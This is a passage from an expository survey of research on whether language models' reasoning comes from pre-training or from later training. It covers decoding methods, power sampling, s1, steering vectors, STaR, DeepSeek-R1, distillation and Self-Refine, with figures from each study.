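If base models have learned procedures, their poor performance on plain questions needs explaining. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, attributed it to the way software picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Wang and Zhou instead took the ten most probable first tokens and continued each greedily, with no instruction to reason and no worked examples.

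In one GSM8K problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer wants 16. Google's PaLM-2 Large gave $60 with greedy decoding. In one of the answers that began differently, the model worked out the full price of 16 glasses, subtracted the discount on eight of them and got $64, the correct answer.

To pick this answer out of the ten, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in each one. A majority vote would have failed, because most of the other answers were 60. For each token of the final answer, they took the difference between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, then averaged these differences. The greedy answer scored 0.029 and the correct one 0.994. Across the first 100 problems in GSM8K, the highest-scoring of the ten answers followed a chain of thought 88% of the time.

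This raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Mistral-7B, a smaller open-weight model, rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. Taking a majority vote over ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6% and 12.9%, because the models nearly always began with a direct answer. The gains are good evidence of a latent ability, since a different first word gives the model no information about how to solve the problem.

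The results are also evidence that pre-training supplied only a limited ability. In a task where the model must say which way up a coin ends after several possible flips, the method raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four, where guessing gives about 50%. Wang and Zhou found that correct chains were common when a problem took one or two steps and hard to find when it took three or more. They concluded that on such artificial tasks, worked examples in a prompt play a "teaching" role, and the model mostly copies their pattern. A prompt may therefore supply a method on some tasks, rather than elicit an ability the model already has, as it may on others.

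### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the effect of reinforcement learning without training. Several researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning only makes a base model's more probable solutions even more probable, partly because the trained model's advantage over the base model tends to disappear when both get many attempts. If so, it should be possible to get the same effect by sampling from the base model differently.

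Karan and Du raise the probability p of each complete text to a power α, then rescale the results to add up to one. This is the power distribution, written p^α. With α = 4, which they found worked best, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also sharpens a model's choices, but only one token at a time, without accounting for what each token leads to. Suppose a model can start an answer with token A, which leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, or token B, which leads to three different solutions with 20% each. Ordinary sampling picks A 40% of the time. At the low temperature that corresponds to α = 4, the weights are 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, so A's share falls to 16%. The power distribution raises each solution's probability to the fourth power before adding them up. This gives weights of 0.4⁴ for A and 3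 × 0.2⁴ for B, so A's share rises to 84%. The power distribution therefore favours tokens that lead to a few very probable solutions over tokens that lead to many less probable ones.

Nobody can calculate p^α exactly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. But it is easy to compare two given texts, and that is all a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings requires. The sampler takes a draft x, picks a position in it at random and lets the model rewrite everything from there on, which gives a new draft x′. It accepts the new draft with probability

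min{ 1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)] }

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of getting x′ by rewriting x. More probable drafts usually replace less probable ones, but the reverse can happen too, so the sampler doesn't get stuck on the first good draft. With enough rewrites, the drafts follow p^α. Karan and Du build the text in blocks of 192 tokens and try ten rewrites after adding each block. On MATH-500 this took about 8.8 times as many tokens as writing one answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, with similar accuracy.

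The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The reinforcement learning used competition mathematics problems, which prepared the models for MATH-500 but not for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
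| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics for both Qwen models, and beat it on programming. It used no checker or extra training, so the ability to produce these answers was already in the weights. But most of the gain over ordinary sampling on mathematics came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation. The Phi results are weaker evidence than they seem, because reinforcement learning barely helped that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

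Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison on harder problems and got a different result. With Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME 2024, power sampling solved 9.6% of the problems, compared with 16.7% for greedy decoding and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, it did no better than greedy decoding. These results were partly due to the sampler, which more often repeated itself or used up its 8,192 tokens before answering, so a better sampler might improve them. So far, sharpening a base model has matched reinforcement learning only on fairly easy problems.

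To find what the base model lacked, Zhang and colleagues then let it write, but inserted the next token preferred by the model trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' preferences differed. Training had raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and these substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of that improvement. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% by itself, so a different first word again brought out some reasoning.

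The later tokens are harder to interpret. Four per cent of a typical response is about 250 tokens, which is enough to guide a solution. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's tokens. So the base model could continue well after a good choice of token, but its probabilities didn't reliably identify that choice. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution also differs from the base model mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. Sharpening therefore acts at the right sort of points, but on hard problems it doesn't select tokens well enough there.

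### A thousand training examples

Light fine-tuning is a stronger intervention than a change of decoding. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how little fine-tuning would produce a reasoning model. They collected 59,000 questions and had one of Google's reasoning models write a solution to each. They then chose 1,000 examples, leaving out badly formatted questions and any that two Qwen models could already answer, and favouring long solutions and a wide range of subjects. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500.

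They also controlled how long the resulting model, s1-32B, reasoned, using a technique called budget forcing. The model writes a special marker when it finishes thinking. To cut the reasoning short, the software inserts the marker itself. To prolong it, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model then continues and often checks its work. In one example, s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and found the third after the added word. Prolonging the reasoning let the model solve two more of the 30 AIME problems, raising its score to 56.7%. Gains levelled off after about six extensions, and too many could send the model into a loop.

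Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that the model had met large amounts of reasoning in pre-training and that their 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. They offered this as a hypothesis, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the same model, says the result reveals it. Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, hardly better than training on the 1,000. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the model can't have benefited mainly from learning right answers. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer, and the models still got better at reasoning. However, such solutions can contain many correct steps, and a model could learn from those.

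Other facts about s1-32B fit the hypothesis less well. It was trained from a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show that the ability came from pre-training. A majority vote over as many as 64 attempts by that original model did not match s1-32B, so plain sampling didn't bring the ability out. A model of similar size trained on 800,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6% on AIME. If a thousand examples had activated all the ability the model already had, the additional examples should have added little, unless they were better.

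### Steering a base model towards reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, intervened inside the network without changing its weights. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models and tried to rebuild the difference from a few simple parts.

Venhoff and colleagues began by sorting the steps that each reasoning model takes. As a model processes a sentence, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over each sentence of the model's reasoning, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each average as a mixture of a few recurring patterns. They allowed very few patterns in total, between 5 and 15 in the final versions. They then used another language model to describe, from example sentences, what each pattern did in the reasoning.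 A pattern might correspond to checking an intermediate result or going back to try another approach.

For each category they then built a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the base model's activations a little over a third of the way through its layers. They ran the base model over text written by the reasoning model and identified the positions where the two models gave different most likely next tokens. The autoencoder assigned each of these positions to a category. They trained each category's vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. A separate small network learned how strongly to apply the vector at each position.

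The finished hybrid runs both models side by side and writes the next token when they agree on it. When they disagree, the autoencoder assigns the reasoning model's activations to a category, the software adds the matching vector to the base model, and the base model generates the token. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, MATH-500 and another set of 1,000 competition problems. Recovery is the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closes. The table shows average recovery over the three tests, and a negative value means steering made the base model worse.

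| Reasoning model | MATH-500: base, hybrid, reasoning model (%) | Average recovery (%) | Tokens steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained by reinforcement learning* | | | |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 27.3, 36.2, 36.6 | 95 | 5–7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1, 55.2, 58.6 | 81 | 5–9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 63.9, 75.7, 87.6 | 62 | 6–7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8 | 68 | 12 |
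| *Distilled from DeepSeek-R1* | | | |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.5, 68.1, 93.4 | −2 | 12–16 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 32.3, 33.1, 94.0 | −3 | 13–18 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 63.4, 69.5, 97.0 | 19 | 13–15 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5 | 20 | 23–24 |
| *Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning* | | | |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9, 66.3, 98.3 | 20 | 22–29 |

Across the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the difference while steering between 5% and 12% of tokens. For the four distilled models, the hybrids recovered about 8% on average, or 11% with QwQ-32B included, although they steered a larger share of tokens.

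Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, so it strengthens behaviors the base model already shows occasionally. The model mainly learns when to use them. Distillation makes the model imitate a teacher, which may reason in ways that the base model can't, and a vector can't bring out those ways of reasoning. Larger base models would already have more of the teacher's methods, which would account for the higher recovery at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

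The two 32-billion-parameter models give the fairest comparison. Both came from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar scores on MATH-500, but steering recovered 60% of the improvement for the one trained by reinforcement learning and 15% for the distilled one. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models are much less alike because they had different base models. The distilled one's base model already scored 66.5% on MATH-500, more than the other reasoning model's 58.6% after training. Venhoff and colleagues accept that the low recovery for distilled models may come from a weakness in how they found the steering vectors.

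They checked whether every part of the hybrid was necessary, using the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning. The full version recovered about 77% on two of the tests. Choosing the category at random cut this to between 20% and 28%. The hybrids did worse than the base models when the vectors pointed in random directions. Steering at random positions made the smaller hybrid worse than its base model, while the larger one recovered 28%. So the directions correspond to something in the base model, and the results depend heavily on when they are used.

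The base model can't provide this timing. The reasoning model has to run throughout, and it determines where to steer and which category to use. The base model's ability is therefore latent in a fairly weak sense, since bringing it out takes a second model that has already been trained to reason. Recovery was also lower for the two larger models than for the two smaller ones. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter hybrid made up only half of the difference, so reinforcement learning may have taught that model more than timing. These results are limited to mathematics, because the categories were too specific to calculation for other subjects.

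The findings on distillation also make the hypothesis about s1-32B harder to accept, because the thousand examples it was trained on also came from another model. But a thousand examples may be too few to teach a model new ways of reasoning, though 800,000 could. Nobody has tested this by steering the model s1-32B was trained from.

### Failure outside the training data

All these interventions worked on familiar kinds of problems. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that they can't work on any others. In their view, a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down when a question departs from those patterns even moderately.

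Nobody can say exactly what data a commercial model was trained on, so the researchers trained their own models from scratch on an artificial task. The model is given a short string of letters and has to apply two operations in turn, writing the result of each. One operation replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A model got every answer right on combinations of operations from its training data. When the researchers trained models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, 0.01% of the answers were correct.

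Suppose the combination missing from training is to replace the letters twice, which should turn APPLE into NCCYR and then back into APPLE. In their written steps, the models got the first result right but then tended to continue with the nearest combination from training, which would move the first letter to the end and give CCYRN. They had learned both operations but not how to combine them freely. They also failed on strings of three or five letters after training on strings of four.

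Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. It states that the expected error on new questions is at most

training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible error on one question and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the new questions differ from the training data. But this is only an upper limit. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B and rules nothing out. The theorem thus allows a model to fail on unfamiliar questions without implying that it will. The case rests on the experiments.

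One objection is that results from small models trained on toy data may not apply to large ones. A model trained on two operations in three combinations doesn't need to learn that operations can be combined at will, whereas a large model has been trained on countless operations in countless combinations. Zhao and colleagues concede that their task may miss much of the richness of natural language. They did get similar results with models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The fine-tuned models are better evidence, but the objection remains, because fine-tuning on narrow data can make a large model follow the pattern in that data, whatever it could do before.

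Prystawski and colleagues' models were also small and trained only on artificial data, but they linked variables that had never appeared together in training. Their samples contained a great many overlapping groups of variables in random order, while Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on just three combinations. Variety in the training data seems likely to determine whether a model learns steps it can recombine. If so, the results from toy tasks probably understate what large-scale pre-training supplies.

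Another of Zhao and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with the elicitation view. They fine-tuned a model that had solved practically none of the problems involving the missing combination, and it quickly learned to solve them when examples of that combination made up about 0.015% of the data. A model that already has the parts of an ability can therefore learn the ability from very few examples, even if it didn't have it in any useful sense beforehand. This weakens the inference from s1-32B that the ability was already present, because that inference rests mainly on how few examples the training took.

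## The view that training on worked reasoning creates the ability

Extra tokens help a model only if it has learned to use them well. Researchers who hold the third view think it learns this mainly from training aimed at reasoning, either by imitating worked solutions or by being rewarded for correct answers reached in steps. Their evidence comes from experiments in which writing out steps helped a model little before such training and a great deal after it.

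### Scratchpads

Shortly before chain-of-thought prompting became known, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to teach models to write out steps in a space called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, for example, a model is trained to add 9 and 7, write down 6 and a carry of 1, add 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, and then give the answer, 86.

"Show Your Work" (Nye et al., 2021) fine-tuned pre-trained models with up to a billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models trained to write out the intermediate steps in a scratchpad learned to add. Models trained only on the sums and their answers did not, even at the largest size. On numbers with nine or ten digits, longer than any in the training data, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one did better the larger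 they were.

Running a computer program is a harder test, because every program needs different steps. Nye and colleagues asked a model with 137 billion parameters to predict the output of short Python programs written by people. Here the scratchpad was a trace, which lists each line of code as it runs and the value of every variable afterwards. The table shows the percentage of programs for which the model gave the right output on all three inputs tested.

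| Fine-tuning data | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| 374 programming tasks | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| The same tasks and 17,000 programs the model wrote for them | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| All of these, programs from coding contests and single lines of code | – | 26.6 |

Writing a trace halved the model's accuracy when it had little training, but was the much better method after more training. If written steps helped simply by giving the network more runs, they should have helped in both cases. The model generated the additional programs, but a Python interpreter ran them and produced the correct traces, so the model was learning from something more reliable than its own predictions.

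Some of the results also fit the view that prompting brings out existing abilities. When Nye and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt of the 137-billion-parameter model, without fine-tuning it, its accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. But an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 polynomials scored 31.8% with direct answers and 50.7% with a scratchpad. On this task, the much smaller fine-tuned model was more accurate even when answering directly than the large model was when it wrote out its steps.

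*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad stores intermediate results but doesn't check them. Someone also has to provide the correct steps for training. Nye and colleagues suggested avoiding this need by rewarding a model for correct answers, with a larger reward for using fewer tokens.

### STaR: training a model on its own correct reasoning

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own training examples. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers but only about ten examples of worked reasoning. It runs in a loop:

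1. Put the worked examples in the prompt, and have the model write reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discard the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. If its new reasoning ends in that answer, keep it but delete the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
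4. Fine-tune the original pre-trained model on all the reasoning kept.
5. Return to the first step with the newly trained model, and continue until accuracy stops rising.

Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original weights to avoid overfitting, so improvements carry over from one round to the next only through the examples.

Without the hints, this is close to reinforcement learning. If J is the expected number of correct answers, the direction in which to change the weights to raise it is

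∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x) ]

where x is a question, y its correct answer, and r and ŷ the reasoning and answer the model produces. The sum runs over all questions, and E is the average over the model's possible attempts. The term 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts drop out, just as they do in the second step of the loop. A question that the model never solves contributes nothing. The hints get around this problem, because a model can often find reasoning that leads to an answer it has been given, even if it couldn't find the answer itself.

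Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its scores are low by current standards, but the comparison between methods is still informative.

| Method with GPT-J | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, direct answer | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Examples in the prompt, written reasoning | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
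| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Before training, writing out its reasoning made almost no difference to how many GSM8K word problems GPT-J solved. After training on its own reasoning, it solved nearly twice as many as when it was fine-tuned on answers alone. On CommonsenseQA, the trained model came close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 model about 30 times its size. The gain was larger still on addition with a scratchpad, where GPT-J went from less than 1% of two-digit sums correct to 32% after one round of training with hints. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers alone.

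STaR needs a model that can already reason a little. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 couldn't get the loop started even on addition. The filter also checks only the final answer. On a question with five options, bad reasoning leads to the correct answer about a fifth of the time, and the model then learns from that reasoning. Sampling at a higher temperature to collect more correct answers made the trained models worse, because more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main baseline, describes another problem, that the model's confidence often becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

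Worked reasoning can also be useful as part of broader fine-tuning. *The Flan Collection* examined instruction tuning, supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. Training on a mixture of prompts with examples, without examples and with chains of thought improved performance by at least 2% in every setting tested. This figure is for the whole mixture, so it doesn't show how much the chains of thought contributed.

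### Reinforcement learning at a large scale

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made reasoning models widely known. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, including to correct mistakes and to try a different approach when one fails. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and also with the logarithm of the computation spent on each answer. OpenAI published little about how the training worked, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has noted, so outsiders can't tell how much of o1's ability came from reward and how much from worked examples.

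The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method a few months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, is a particularly clear test of training by reward, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek instructed the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separately marked sections.

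In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming, science or logic. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the required format. It then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

where r is the attempt's own reward. The update makes attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less so. Suppose that all 16 attempts have the right format and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If 4 of them are correct, each correct one gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

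Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. Its accuracy on the hardest level of MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Some of this increase may be due to the longer answers. But "wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after about step 8,000, so the style of reasoning seems to have changed too.

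Accuracy and length could have risen together without one causing the other. A change at step 8,200 of training gives better evidence of a causal link. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped. By then, the model had evidently learned to use additional tokens.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek made a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1, by starting again from the same base model and alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The first fine-tuning stage used several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. The version that followed scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. Later stages raised it to 79.8%. The worked examples therefore made the reasoning more readable,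 but most of the improvement in mathematics was possible without them. R1 also solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after its training, so its results don't depend on having seen the test.

DeepSeek then checked whether a model without this training could match R1 with the same amount of computation. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens than R1 did but hardly improved GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek argues that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas R1 can notice an error and go back. But the two models also differ in their pre-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

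### What the base model contributed

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of worked reasoning after pre-training, but the pre-training data already included a great deal of it. The data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the best ones.

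To test whether training with rewards could work without reasoning copied from other models, DeepSeek used it on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. So a model can benefit from reward training without having read a reasoning model's output. But Qwen2-Math-7B specialised in mathematics, and it may already have learned to reason from ordinary worked solutions.

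DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on a different 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Both models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek concluded that this kind of training needs a sufficiently large base model. Since Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded at the same size as one of the models that failed, what a model has learned before reinforcement learning probably matters as well as its size.

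The developers' descriptions are compatible with the elicitation view. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that training reasoning models meant "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". DeepSeek also writes of unlocking a potential that pre-trained models already have. "Unlocking" implies that the capability was already there, as those who credit pre-training believe. A supporter of the third view could reply that a potential to learn is not yet an ability. The base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before training, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether it already had the ability to solve most of the rest, or whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability.

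### Distillation into smaller models

The case that training can give a model something new is stronger for imitation. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them worked reasoning, and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them without any reinforcement learning. The examples totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in pre-training. Separately, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for one of the six, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, with GPT-4o for comparison.

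| Model | One attempt (%) | Majority vote over 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 52.7 |

The two versions of Qwen2.5-32B differ only in how they were trained after pre-training. The distilled version did better with a single attempt than the version trained by reinforcement learning did with a vote over 64 attempts, so much more test-time computation did not make up for the difference in training. Even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the larger model trained by reinforcement learning when each had one attempt. Qwen2.5-32B evidently learned methods by imitating R1 that it had not found through its own trial and error. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, in which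 steering a base model reproduced little of what distillation had added.

Training also increased the benefit of making more attempts. Voting added 4 points to GPT-4o's score and 24 to the smallest distilled model's. This suggests that distillation made the correct answer the most common one on many more problems.

However, distillation needs a teacher model that can already reason, so it can explain how the ability spreads from one model to another but not how it first arose. DeepSeek concluded that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

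### Why the same reward helps some models more than others

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found that training with reward did not work equally well on two similar models, which suggests that reward alone is not enough to create the ability to reason at length. They trained two base models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

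Qwen and Llama both played badly at first. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%. After around 30 steps, Qwen had begun to write much longer answers and get more of them right, which Llama never did to the same extent.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the models worked before training. They used another language model to count four habits in their answers:

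- checking a result;
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working;
- setting a subgoal;
- working backwards from the target.

Qwen showed all four behaviors far more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which rarely backtracked. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what appears in successful attempts, so it can't reinforce backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

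Gandhi and colleagues tested this explanation by priming Llama, which means fine-tuning it briefly before reinforcement learning. The examples were Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, wrote to show particular habits. After priming with examples that included backtracking, the same reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level or above it. They also primed Llama with empty chains, or with chains of placeholder tokens as long as the real examples. Llama then finished at 30% to 35%, about the same as without priming, so a habit of writing longer answers was not enough.

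Priming worked equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so Llama must have learned something about how to search for a solution. Like the wrong solutions in Chandra and colleagues' experiments, these examples can contain many correct steps. In a failed Countdown attempt, all the arithmetic may be correct, and it may be right to try another combination after getting 29 instead of 32. Such an example teaches a sound procedure even though it misses the target. Reinforcement learning then supplied the information about which answers were correct. When Llama had been primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning also strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

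This result counts against the claim that reward alone creates the ability, but it supports the claim that worked reasoning does, since Llama learned the missing habits by imitation. It also fits the elicitation view, because brief fine-tuning might have brought out habits already latent in Llama. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how often unprimed Llama would solve these problems given many more attempts, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

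In their last experiment, they intervened during continued pre-training. They searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. They then made one set of documents that showed the four habits and another that showed almost none, each with 8.3 million tokens. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same format, as questions, thoughts and answers. They continued Llama's pre-training on one set or the other, then trained it with reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama matched Qwen when it had trained on the first set, but improved little when it had trained on the second. Because a Qwen model rewrote both sets, its general style can't account for the difference.

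These examples were not about Countdown, so the habits carried over from general mathematics to the game. It is less clear how far they would help elsewhere. Countdown has few rules, and a player can check any attempt with simple arithmetic, which makes trying combinations and backtracking unusually effective. Gandhi and colleagues expect the same principle to hold in other fields, but think the most useful habits may differ in programming or creative writing.

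## Whether a model can correct its own answers without being trained to

Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model learned to check its work and backtrack only after training on examples of these habits. A user can also prompt a model to check its answer, without changing its weights. If this worked on every task, it would be strong evidence that test-time computation is a source of ability in its own right. In 2023, such prompting worked on several kinds of writing and programming tasks but mostly failed on reasoning problems. Newer models do better, but developers have trained many of them in ways that encourage checking.

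### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned the idea into a loop:

1. Draft: the model receives the task and writes a first answer.
2. Feedback: the same model receives the task and its latest draft, and writes what is wrong with the draft and how to fix it.
3. Stopping rule: the loop ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in these experiments, or earlier if the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score.
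4. Revision: otherwise, the model receives the task with all the drafts and feedback so far, writes a new draft and returns to the second step.

The last draft is the answer. The prompts include a few examples of useful feedback, which points to a particular fault and proposes a fix. In one case, the model had written a program that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. It then commented that the loop was slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better, and it used the formula in the next draft.

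The table shows results for two of the models. For the dialogue, sentiment and acronym tasks, the figures show how often judges preferred each version. The figures for the other tasks are scores.

| Task | ChatGPT: first draft, Self-Refine | GPT-4: first draft, Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 11.4, 43.2 | 3.8, 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 40.1, 59.9 | 25.4, 74.6 |
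| Making code faster | 23.9, 27.5 | 27.3, 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.7, 63.1 | 27.4, 56.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | 27.2, 37.2 | 30.4, 56.0 |
| Writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | 44.0, 67.0 | 15.0, 45.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.8, 75.0 | 92.9, 93.1 |

Mathematics was the only task on which performance hardly improved. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good, because a solution with one wrong step can read as smoothly as a correct one. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, so the models could repair some of their errors once told they had made one. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of maths and code. The feedback had put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model had carried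 out good feedback badly in only the remaining 6%.

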